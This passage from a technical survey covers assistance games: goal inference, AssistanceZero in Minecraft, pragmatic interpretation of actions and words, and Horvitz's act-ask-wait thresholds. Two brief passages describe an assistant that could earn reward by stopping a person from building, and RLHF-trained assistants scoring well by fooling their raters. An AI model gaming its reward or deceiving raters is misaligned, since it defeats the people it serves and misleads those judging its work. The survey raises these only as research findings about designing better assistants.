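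To update its belief, though, the assistant needs to know the person's whole strategy as well as the action it has seen. In the office-supplies game, suppose the robot sees the person make one of each item. If the person maximizes immediate reward, θ is exactly 0.5. If the person is teaching optimally, θ could be anywhere from 0.446 to 0.554, and if the person makes one of each whenever θ is in the middle third, θ could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.67. Pragmatic inference is the study of how to interpret actions correctly when the person may be choosing them to inform.

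The reduction has practical limits. The coordinator has to choose a rule that assigns an action to every goal, and with three possible actions and 20 possible goals there are about 3.5 billion such rules. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation describes ways to exploit the structure of the problem so that solving the game takes roughly as long as solving an ordinary POMDP of similar size, but ordinary POMDPs are already hard to solve. A bigger obstacle is that no coordinator exists. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that nobody can program a person to follow a prescribed strategy.

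Designers of most working systems therefore simplify the problem. They choose a fixed model of how people with each θ behave, treat the person as part of the environment, and look for the assistant's best response. This is also a POMDP, in which θ is hidden and the person's actions are evidence about it. Like Fern's hidden-goal model, it assumes that the person's habits are fixed, and the assistant will recognize teaching only if the model of the person includes it.

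### Learning a goal first and acting on it afterwards

A more obvious design splits the work between two modules. One estimates what the person wants, by watching or by asking questions, and the other acts on that estimate. This design is usually called *reward learning*, and IRL is one form of it. Rohin Shah and colleagues argue against the split in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020).

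In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the sensible plan is to make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling she wants, and finish the pie.

A reward-learning robot can't plan to make the crust now and ask Alice about the filling later, because it has one module for asking questions and another for acting, and neither can do both. Suppose Alice gets home at six, the crust takes an hour, and filling and baking take another. If the robot has to learn her preference before it acts, it starts at six and the pie is ready at eight. If it acts on the estimate it has, the pie can be ready when she arrives, but with three equally likely fillings it will be the wrong pie two times out of three. A robot playing an assistance game makes the crust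 before six, asks Alice when she arrives, and has the right pie ready at seven. It can do this because it treats a question as one more action, with benefits and drawbacks, and can plan around an answer it expects to hear later.

Alternating between the learning and acting modules doesn't fix this, because the acting module still can't plan around what the learning module will learn later. Making the crust first, for example, is a good idea only because Alice will be there to ask later.

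The office-supplies game is an exception because all the learning comes before all the acting. The robot's half of the problem is therefore reward learning, in which it estimates θ and then maximizes the estimated reward. The person's half still differs from reward learning, because someone who knows that a learner is watching has reason to behave differently. The integrated design therefore helps most when people are available throughout a task and parts of the work don't depend on what they want. It helps less when a person gives instructions once and leaves.

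Assistance games take a lot of computation to solve, because the assistant has to consider every goal the person might have, how its beliefs would change after each thing the person might do, and what it should do in each case. For years this limited them to toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals.

### AssistanceZero and the Minecraft houses

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger game based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The person wants to build a particular house, and θ is the block-by-block plan for it. The assistant can't see this plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players earn one point when a block brings the building closer to the plan and lose one when a block takes it further away. The game is a good test of assistance because some help, such as digging out a foundation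 that the person has outlined, requires little knowledge of the goal, while other help, such as decorating, requires a lot.

The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error. It worked only when the assistant knew the plan. A simulated person placed or broke 200 blocks on average when building alone, and 203 with a PPO assistant that didn't know the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy to learn from, because it also depended on what the person did and because even a sensible guess about the house was often wrong. Early in training, the assistant learned that placing blocks usually loses points, so it did almost nothing.

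Laidlaw and colleagues then tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. Together with an extra incentive to place correct blocks, this reduced the number of human actions to 191. But the two players no longer shared a reward. The researchers warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by stopping the person from building, so that it could place the blocks itself.

*AssistanceZero*, their own algorithm, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program from DeepMind that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search ahead because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. An assistant can't, because it knows neither what the person will do next nor what earns points. The network in AssistanceZero therefore has four outputs, or "heads":

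- a policy head, which suggests actions for the assistant
- a value head, which estimates how much reward is still to come
- a reward-parameter head, which predicts θ, in this case the type of block that belongs in each position
- a human-action head, which predicts what the person will do next.

AlphaZero already had the policy and value heads. The other two heads predict the person's response to an action and the resulting reward, so the search can simulate both. During training, each of the four heads is corrected for its own errors, so the network can learn to predict houses even while it still builds poorly.

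With AssistanceZero, the simulated person needed 158 actions instead of 200, and the pair completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the person alone. The assistant built about 27% of the house. After training, it did just as well using only its policy head, without search, which suggests that its advantage over PPO came from how it learned rather than from extra computation while it helped.

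Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the assistant on real people. After one practice build, each participant built the same house four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human player. Participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra row. It treated the broken blocks as evidence about the whole plan, whereas an assistant that only followed orders would have left the rest of the row in place.

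The comparison with imitation is less decisive than it looks from the ratings. The imitation-trained assistant learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions, but its examples of assistance came from only nine sessions with a human expert. This assistant corresponds to an early stage of chatbot training. The later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of responses shape the model, has no natural counterpart in this game, so the researchers left it out. The result is good evidence that large assistance games can be solved, but weaker evidence that solving them works better than the best alternative. Participants could also see the finished house as a transparent blueprint, so they knew θ exactly, as the theory requires, whereas many people who ask for help don't know exactly what they want.

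### The model of the person

All of this training used simulated people, because no volunteer could play as many games as the algorithm requires. An assistant trained this way is only as good as the simulation, and planning further ahead will not correct a wrong model of people.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of people, using recordings of five players over 18 sessions. The two models that assumed people pursue the reward more or less optimally were the worst at predicting what players did next. One of these approximated the noisily rational formula that underlies most IRL, and its prediction error was 12.2, against about 2 for models trained on the recordings. The simulated builders also worked much too fast, finishing around 80% of a house in three minutes, when real players had finished 25%.

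Three models only imitated the recordings. They predicted single actions well, but small errors accumulated, and after ten minutes they had completed at most 41% of a house, compared with 80% for real players. The most useful models combined imitation with planning by searching for good moves among those a person would be likely to make. They predicted actions almost as well as pure imitation and built at nearly the human pace. The assistants trained with them were generally the best at helping the other simulated people too, and Laidlaw and colleagues used one of these assistants in the study with real participants.

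This is a more practical way to handle unknown biases than choosing a β, but it depends on designers already knowing the person's goal. The researchers knew which house each of the five players wanted, so they could observe how people act when they have that kind of goal. For most of what people want, nobody has a specification of the goal to compare their behavior with.

### Guarantees for learning together

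AssistanceZero comes with no proof that it will perform well. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first efficient learning algorithms with such a proof, for a simpler game that the players repeat many times. In each round, the person has some preference θ, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive a reward, which the assistant can see, unlike in the original game.

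At first, the players have not agreed on what the person's actions mean. The person has to choose actions that both earn reward and convey θ, and the assistant has to learn to interpret them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by *assistance regret*, the gap between what the players earned and what they would have earned with the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight.

Checking every pair of strategies to find the best one is infeasible, because ten preferences and ten possible actions for each player give 10²⁰ pairs. An assistant's strategy is like a menu that lists one response to each thing the person might do, and the person picks whatever suits the current θ. Adding a good item helps more when the menu is short than when it is long. Mathematicians call this property of diminishing returns *submodularity*, and when it holds, efficient methods can get close to the best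 choice.

The new algorithms guarantee about 63% (exactly 1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best pair, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as the game goes on. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problems that most computer scientists believe are different turn out to be the same. This limit applies to the worst case, and many games may be much easier.

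In this method, the person changes strategy rarely, which gives the assistant time to work out the current one. The assistant adapts quickly by running a separate learning process for each action the person might take. Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a change of strategy through a sequence of actions, the total shortfall grows roughly as the square root of T, which is the best possible rate apart from minor factors. Halving the average then takes only about four times as many rounds.

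The guarantee holds only if the assistant and the person each follow a specified algorithm, and the person's would require a substantial calculation after each round. The person's preferences may change over time, but their sequence must be fixed before the game begins, so they can't respond to what happens in it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if preferences do respond, there are fundamental limits to what an assistant can learn. The guarantee therefore wouldn't cover a music service whose suggestions gradually alter its listeners' tastes. It also doesn't cover the original assistance game, in which one θ lasts through a long interaction, a case the researchers leave for future work.

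### Assistance games in conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues end by sketching how to train a chatbot with an assistance game. Messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task, shown to a language model playing the user but not to the assistant. Another language model, also given the description, would judge at the end whether the assistant had accomplished the task. Because the judge knows the real goal, an assistant that fooled the user would still score badly, whereas under RLHF an assistant can score well by fooling the person who rates it. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests the finished program must pass. Some would be hidden from the user, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed.

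In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply the game to language models without any training. Here the state includes the conversation so far, and θ is the user's intent, expressed in ordinary language. They fix a model of how users answer and correct the assistant, which turns the game into a POMDP, as with the Minecraft houses.

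Nobody can list every intent that a sentence could express, so REVOIR, the system built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, keeps a small set of guesses. A language model generates the guesses from the conversation and rates how well each fits what the user has said. These ratings replace the likelihoods in Bayes' rule, because the probabilities that a language model assigns to the user's exact words often depend on irrelevant details such as typos and length. The system then estimates how well each possible action would serve each guessed intent, and uses the results to decide whether to act or ask a question.

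In a test on household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A system that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked, so the gain can't come simply from having more information. Language models played the users in these tests. REVOIR was given a different model of the user from the one that generated the answers, which makes the test harder and more realistic. But both models may differ from real people in the same ways.

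*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) takes another approach, describing a coding assistant that does not try to infer what the programmer wants to build. It is trained to write code that a language model can easily predict and to stop where the code becomes unpredictable, leaving the important design decisions to the programmer. This avoids confident mistakes about someone's goal, but it limits the assistant to predictable work. How useful this is varies with the task. In the Minecraft game, an assistant that built only when it was confident of the person's next move saved a simulated player about five actions out of 245, while one trained by AssistanceZero saved 66.

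## Reading words and actions in context

People leave a lot out of their requests and expect the listener to fill it in. "Can you hold that door?" could refer to any door in a corridor, but the listener usually knows it means the one the speaker is walking toward. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice gave an influential account of how this works. His *cooperative principle* holds that speakers try to be useful to their listeners. He divided it into four maxims: give the right amount of information (Quantity), be truthful (Quality), be relevant (Relation) and be clear (Manner). When a speaker's literal words seem to fall short of the principle, listeners look for a meaning that would satisfy it. A customer who asks whether there is any decaf probably wants a cup of it, because a plain "yes" would be no use.

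### A one-word order

The *rational speech act* model, which Noah Goodman and other cognitive scientists developed, expresses Grice's idea in terms of probabilities. It describes three people. A *literal listener* hears a word and considers everything it could truthfully describe. A *speaker* chooses a word that would lead the literal listener to the intended meaning. A *pragmatic listener* knows how the speaker chooses and works backward from the word to the meaning.

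Suppose a counter sells hot decaf, hot regular and iced regular, all equally popular. A customer in a hurry says only "hot". A literal listener gives hot decaf and hot regular a probability of 50% each. A pragmatic listener also considers what else the customer could have said.

| Drink wanted | Chance that a literal listener picks the right drink | Chance that the speaker says "hot" |
|---|---|---|
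| Hot decaf | 1/2 after "hot", 1 after "decaf" | 1/3 |
| Hot regular | 1/2 after "hot", 1/2 after "regular" | 1/2 |
| Iced regular | 1 after "iced", 1/2 after "regular" | 0 |

The speaker in this table chooses each word in proportion to its chance of success. By Bayes' rule, the pragmatic listener gives hot regular a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 60%. Someone who wanted decaf had a better word available and would probably have used it.

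This speaker is noisily rational, with β = 1, and values a word by the logarithm of its chance of success. At β = 4, the speaker chooses words more carefully, and the probability of hot regular rises to 89%. But if the customer just said the first true word that came to mind, the literal listener's 50% is correct.

### Actions chosen to teach

People can choose actions, like words, to inform. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) build this into the assistance game in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. The person is noisily rational, and the value of an action is the total reward the pair can expect after it, given the goal and what the robot currently believes. That value therefore includes the benefit of anything the robot learns from it.

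The robot uses this model of the person to interpret their actions. This makes the problem circular, because the value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which actions are valuable to people with each goal. Fisac and colleagues look for a *pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium*, where the two are consistent, and calculate it by working backward from the last step of the task.

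In one example, a person wants to make soup, but the robot starts out believing that they want salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Salad also needs spinach, while soup needs the robot to purée the tomatoes. On the second turn, the person waits. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which doesn't assume the person is trying to teach it, fails to work out that they want soup. A pragmatic robot, which does assume this, infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to make that clear, so waiting suggests soup. The person does the same things in both cases, but only the pragmatic robot helps finish the soup.

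Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often the pair would cook the right dish when there were four recipes and the robot had no initial favorite:

| Person's rationality | Ordinary IRL | Pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, neither method does much better than picking a recipe at random. The large gains at higher values come from simulated people who behave exactly as the robot expects. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) also finds a benefit with artificial teachers and learners, especially when the teacher gives only a few demonstrations.

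The person and the robot also need to expect the same convention, as with the routes around the lava. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on whichever convention stands out, such as pressing a blue button to ask for a blue object, and a robot would need to find the same one.

There is some evidence that people choose informative actions. Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *Help me help you*, had 80 pairs of people play an online game with colored blocks. One player had a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C, and the other could help or pass. In one layout, two opening moves would each bring that goal one step closer, but one fit six of the 48 possible goals and the other fit twelve. Players' useful first moves ruled out more rival goals than useful moves picked at random, but this comparison can't show that people teach as systematically as the simulated cooks.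 Helpers also seemed to wait for evidence, passing on more than 40% of their first turns.

### How CLIPS combines words and movements

People often talk while they are doing something, and an assistant can use each to interpret the other. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system called CLIPS that does this. They tested it mainly in a grid puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. The person wants one of four colored gems, which are often behind doors that open only with a key of the same color. The assistant can fetch keys and unlock doors. The person might take a few steps and then say "Can you pass me the red key?" when the grid has three red keys.

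CLIPS handles such a request in five steps:

1. **Goal prior.** It starts by giving every gem the same probability.
2. **Joint plan.** For each gem, it works out how a noisily rational person would plan for the two of them to get it together, including which keys each would fetch. It assumes that the person has such a plan in mind and expects the assistant to do its part. This avoids endless reasoning about what each thinks the other thinks.
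3. **Utterance likelihood.** It picks out the important actions in the next part of each plan, such as handing over a particular key, and forms short commands from them. A language model then estimates how likely someone with each command in mind would be to use the words that the assistant heard. CLIPS adds up these probabilities over all the commands that fit the plan.
4. **Belief update.** It applies Bayes' rule to each gem's probability, using the likelihood of both the person's movements and their words.
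5. **Choice of action.** For each action it could take, it estimates the remaining cost of reaching each gem, and averages these costs using the gems' probabilities. It takes the action with the lowest average.

The commands are short because people mention only the main parts of a plan, as Grice's maxim of Quantity suggests. CLIPS can therefore fill in the rest. In one problem, the person asks for a single red key, but two red doors block the way to the gem they seem to want, so CLIPS fetches two keys. In another, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door when there are two. It's unclear which gem they want, so CLIPS opens the door that leads to both likely ones. In a simulated household, a person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that this means three of each.

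### Why an assistant's own actions are not evidence

The joint plan also includes moves for the assistant. An outsider watching both players would be right to treat those moves as evidence about the goal too, but doing so can badly mislead the assistant.

Suppose there are two gems, and the person is equally likely to want either. They can reach the first alone but need a key from the assistant to reach the second. Their joint plan has the assistant standing still on 90% of turns if the person wants the first gem and 10% if they want the second. The assistant doesn't know which gem the person wants, so it waits for three turns. If it counts its own waiting as evidence, the odds in favor of the first gem become 0.9³ to 0.1³, or 729 to 1. The assistant is then almost certain that the person doesn't need its help, so it keeps standing still. But it waited only because it was uncertain, so its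 waiting is not evidence of what the person wants.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this with the *do-operator*, a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that distinguishes setting a variable's value from observing it. The assistant accounts for how its actions have changed the grid, but updates its beliefs about the goal only from what the person does and says.

### Results and newer tests

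On 30 problems in the grid puzzle, CLIPS gave the true gem an average probability of 0.74. A version that used only the person's words gave it 0.55, and one that used only their movements gave it 0.31, not much better than the 0.25 of a blind guess. A perfect score was impossible because some problems don't contain enough information to identify the gem. On 25 household problems, the three figures were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. In both settings, assistants that took the words literally, without considering the person's goal, needed plans about one and a half times as long.

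Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked 100 people to judge 15 of the grid problems each. These raters gave the true gem an average probability of 0.67. CLIPS's answers correlated with the raters' average answers at 0.93 for the person's goal and 0.96 for how to help, while a typical rater's answers correlated with the average at 0.85 and 0.87. The researchers based the problems on ways of communicating they had seen in earlier studies but chose them to test the use of context, so the results don't show how often everyday requests need this much interpretation.

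CLIPS also has to go through every possible goal, which becomes impractical when there are many. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that infers goals without choosing from a fixed list. It might hear "I want a quick Italian dinner", see the person boil water, and use both to narrow down the possible dishes. It gave steadier predictions than other methods and made significantly fewer mistakes.

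The study's comparison with a general-purpose language model is now out of date. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could interpret images, gave the true gem a probability of only 0.29. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thought weak spatial reasoning and planning might be to blame. Language models have since become much better at planning. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all matched or beat every specialized planning program in two of the eight areas tested in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025).

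*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) reports a newer test of 20 grid problems adapted from the CLIPS study. GPT-4o identified the intended gem in 85% of them and DeepSeek-R1 in 80%, about the same as the 80.4% average of 52 human participants. The five-point gap between the models is a single problem, so it means little. For these scores, the models' prompt included seven worked examples and extra rules, including an instruction to infer which gem the person wanted. With a prompt closer to what the people received, GPT-4o scored 50% and DeepSeek-R1 60%. Both models are now old, and current ones may need less prompting.

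A test of teamwork between language models suggests that understanding a clear speaker takes less inference. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) gave three models different side views of a block structure and had them instruct a fourth, the builder. A builder working alone with every view completed more than 90% of the structure. Teams with the views split between them added only about 6 to 8 percentage points to what was there at the start.

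The researchers then told the builder to check each instruction against Grice's maxims. When GPT-4.1-mini gave the instructions, this raised the team's progress from 5.8 points to 8.7. With the newer GPT-5.4-mini, it made no clear difference (7.9 and 8.4 points). VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that the newer model's instructions were already clear enough to take literally. Checking the maxims helped only when the builder also had a tool for estimating how much each move would help. It also did not make up for bad information. A better builder coped well with ambiguous instructions but not with irrelevant ones.

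Some robots still depend on words that a person would consider unnecessary. *VagueBench* (2026) removed redundant details from instructions to robot-control systems while keeping the meaning. The systems then succeeded about 20% less often than with the full instructions and produced an empty plan about 54% more often.

### When people are not teaching

Pragmatic inference can go wrong if people aren't trying to be informative. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two assistants that infer goals from behavior. The *literal assistant* assumes that the person is simply doing the task, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does. The *pragmatic assistant* assumes that the person is choosing actions to teach it.

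In one of their examples, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking is equally likely to take either, but a person who is teaching always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is off limits, then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is just walking, raises that probability to 67%, while a pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, raises it to 100%. The literal robot has learned less than it could have if the person was teaching, and the pragmatic robot has become certain without good reason if the person was just walking.

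Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where a person and an assistant share a reward, a pragmatic assistant that wrongly assumes the person is teaching does no better than a literal assistant that wrongly assumes the person isn't. The proof starts with a literal assistant and a person who isn't teaching. The literal assistant is by definition the best partner for this person, so replacing it with a pragmatic one can't improve the result. If the assistant stays literal and the person starts teaching in a way that suits it, the result can't get worse. The proof requires only that the person's attempts to teach do no harm.

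They tested this on recorded behavior from 60 people, which Mark Ho and colleagues had collected for *Showing versus doing* in 2016. Participants crossed a grid with three colors of tile. Each color was either safe or lost the participant two points, so there were eight possible combinations. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. Each assistant then guessed the combination from the routes.

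As the proof predicts, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal assistant did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal assistant did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, but the pragmatic assistant should have had a clear advantage here, as it did in simulations.

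One reason the pragmatic assistant didn't come out ahead is that people who try to teach don't all do it in the same way, or all the time. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people in the teaching group, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the others. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the teaching model 70% of the time, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's barely changed. The pragmatic assistant would still have been ahead at that level, so inconsistent teaching explains only part of the result. Real teaching must also differ from the model in ways the researchers couldn't identify.

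Milli and Dragan found that a mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' behavior far better than either alone, but using the mixture did not improve the pragmatic assistant's guesses. A model can become more accurate by better predicting actions that would reveal the goal anyway, but still do badly on the ambiguous ones, where inference matters. Milli and Dragan suggest building simpler robots that people find easier to teach. The earlier experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues supports this idea, since their robot used standard IRL and still learned much more from instructive demonstrations.

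### The ceiling on literal inference

Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac replied in July 2026 with *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They argue that a literal assistant can leave a person with no way to correct it, and illustrate this with a small building game.

A person and a robot have stacked one block on another. Each will add one more, and the person goes first. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the wide shape, and let b be the robot's prior probability that they do.

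The person places a block at the side. A literal robot assumes that someone building the wide shape always does this, and that someone building the tall shape does it half the time, since they can add their two blocks in either order. Bayes' rule gives:

P(wide, given side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

Assuming a more rational person can't raise the posterior above this limit. If b is 0.25, the posterior is 0.4, so the robot still considers the tall shape more likely and completes it by putting its own block on top. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot is certain that they want the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. Whenever b is below 1/3, the posterior after a side block is below 1/2, and neither move can stop the robot from building the wrong shape.

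A pragmatic robot considers how people would choose if they were dealing with a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. Someone who wants the tall shape has a reason to put their block on top, because a side block might lead the literal robot to add another at the side. Suppose each correct block earns one point and each wrong one loses a point. If b is 0.25 and the literal robot has a β of 1, a person who wants the tall shape can expect 1.76 points from a block on top and 1.20 from one at the side. For someone who wants the wide shape, the side is always better. The pragmatic robot can therefore take a side block to mean wide and a top block to mean tall, although both moves were ambiguous before.

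If the person is perfectly rational, one side block makes the pragmatic robot certain that the person wants the wide shape, whatever its prior. At β = 5, its posterior for the wide shape is about 86%. At β = 1, it is only 40%, no higher than the literal robot's maximum.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result in games that meet two conditions. Every goal must have its own signal, meaning that the best actions for one goal are never the best for another. The pair must also be able to signal the goal and still do as well as if the robot had known it from the start. The proof assumes perfectly rational players, and how close to rational real people need to be depends on the imagined literal robot. If that robot hardly ever makes mistakes, someone who wants the tall shape has almost no reason to avoid the side. With a β of 10 for the imagined robot, the person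 would need a β of nearly 80, instead of 5, to send a similarly clear signal. The signal also becomes weak if the imagined robot acts almost at random.

Milli and Dragan's objection still applies in this game. Suppose that a quarter of people want the wide shape, that the robot knows this, and that everyone is perfectly rational. People who aren't teaching choose at random between equally good moves. The pair then builds the right shape this often:

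| | Person is not teaching | Person is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 75% | 75% |
| Pragmatic robot | 62.5% | 100% |

With these numbers, the pragmatic robot does better overall if more than a third of people teach. If 70% do, it builds the right shape about 89% of the time. When b is above 1/3, the two robots behave identically.

Lazarski and Fisac's main point, though, is that the pragmatic robot gives people more control over the result. The literal robot fails everyone who wants the wide shape, and they can do nothing about it. The pragmatic robot fails some people who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side, but they can learn to start on top. This is a good reason to prefer the pragmatic robot when people use it repeatedly and can see what went wrong, but a weaker one when they use it only once or can't tell which of their actions misled it.

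Lazarski and Fisac calculated their results from the model, and nobody has yet tested this with people. They also exclude unusual moves, such as placing a block far from the others, which they expect would usually make a robot stop and do nothing. The person in the game can't speak either. Outside the game, someone could say "both at the side", and even a literal robot would build the right shape.

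## Acting, asking or waiting under uncertainty

The robot in the block-building game has to place its block however unsure it is, but most assistants can act on their best guess, ask a question, or do nothing and let the person carry on. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Two thresholds

In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out a rule for deciding whether a program should act, ask or wait. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* deals with software in which either the person or the program can take the next step. The program estimates the probability that the person has a particular goal, such as scheduling a meeting. Horvitz gives each possible action one value if the person has the goal and another if they don't. For each action, the program weights the two values by their probabilities and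 adds them, then picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose correct help is worth 1 to the person, wrong help costs 2, a question costs 0.1, and doing nothing is worth 0. The person answers truthfully, and the assistant helps only if the answer is yes. The expected values are:

Act: p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2

Ask: p × 1 − 0.1 = p − 0.1

Wait: 0

| Confidence (p) | Act | Ask | Wait | Best choice |
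|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | −0.05 | 0 | Wait |
| 50% | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | Ask |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 | Ask |
| 97% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0 | Act |

Asking becomes better than waiting when the assistant is 10% sure, and acting becomes better than asking at 95%. If the assistant can't ask, it should act when 3p − 2 is above zero, where p is its confidence, which means above about 67%. An assistant that is 80% sure should therefore ask if it can and act otherwise.

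The lower threshold is the penalty for asking divided by the value of correct help. The upper threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the penalty for asking to the penalty for wrong help. If the penalty for wrong help is 20 instead of 2, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.5% sure. If the penalty for wrong help stays at 2 and the penalty for asking is 0.5, asking is best only between 50% and 75% confidence. If the penalty for asking is above about 0.67, asking isn't worthwhile at any confidence level.

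Real answers are less reliable than this, as with the customer at the coffee counter. If people give the wrong answer 5% of the time, asking is best only between about 19% and 92%.

Another simplification is that waiting has a value of zero. In practice the person usually keeps acting, and their next actions may reveal the goal without the assistant having to ask. If a short delay reduces the value by 0.05 and the assistant learns as much from it as from an answer, waiting is better than asking.

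The thresholds also work only if the probabilities are accurate. An assistant that is 96% confident will act without asking. If its guesses at that level are right only 80% of the time, acting has an average value of 0.4, compared with 0.7 for asking. An assistant with a wrong model of the person can therefore skip the questions that would have exposed the error.

### Where the costs come from

Horvitz tried these ideas in LookOut, a program that added scheduling help to Microsoft Outlook. Each time the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. The classifier had been trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in. Users could tell LookOut how good or bad each outcome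 was for them, or set the two thresholds themselves.

The harm from a mistake depends on the situation. An unwanted window does more harm when someone is concentrating, and less when they have a large screen with room to spare. Someone in a hurry loses more by going without help. If that loss is 1, the threshold for acting when the assistant can't ask falls from 67% to 50%. Concentration makes both questions and unwanted actions more annoying. If the harm from each doubles, the upper threshold stays at 95% and the lower one rises from 10% to 20%, so the assistant should ask a busy person fewer questions but act unprompted just as often.

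Good design can reduce the drawbacks of acting, asking or waiting. When the user's goal is unclear, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. If the user didn't answer its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It also delayed its offers, because people want to read a message before they schedule anything. Horvitz timed several users and found that the delay grew with the length of the message, though not linearly. He doesn't report whether people got more done with LookOut than with plain Outlook, or whether they liked it better.

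### Do What I Mean

By then, programmers had faced a version of this three-way choice for almost thirty years. By his own account, Warren Teitelman added "Do What I Mean", or DWIM, to a Lisp programming system in 1970, though Xerox's *Interlisp Reference Manual* (1983) gives the date as 1968. He recalls in *History of Interlisp* that he had once been appalled by a Fortran error message telling him that he had misspelled DIMENSION on line 70. If the computer knew that, he thought, it should have accepted the word and carried on. Later, while working on a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his letters, he realized that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have known what he meant.

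When the system encountered a name it didn't recognize, DWIM compared it with a list of likely names. If the closest match differed only by something like a doubled or swapped letter, DWIM corrected the name and printed a note of the change. If the match was less close, it asked the programmer whether to make the correction. If the programmer didn't answer, it chose yes or no based on how close the match was. People would start a program, go for coffee, and come back to find that DWIM had made several corrections and the program had finished.

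The Interlisp-D Reference Manual's chapter *DWIM* describes two settings. In "trusting" mode, DWIM made most corrections without asking. In "cautious" mode, it asked first, but went ahead with most corrections if the programmer didn't answer. The manual argues that even a wrong correction does no harm. The program had already stopped with an error, so the programmer would have had to step in anyway, and could undo the change. In Horvitz's terms, this argument supports a very low probability threshold for acting. If a wrong correction does 0.1 units of harm and a right one does 1 unit of good, an assistant that can't ask should make any correction with more than about a 9% chance of being right.

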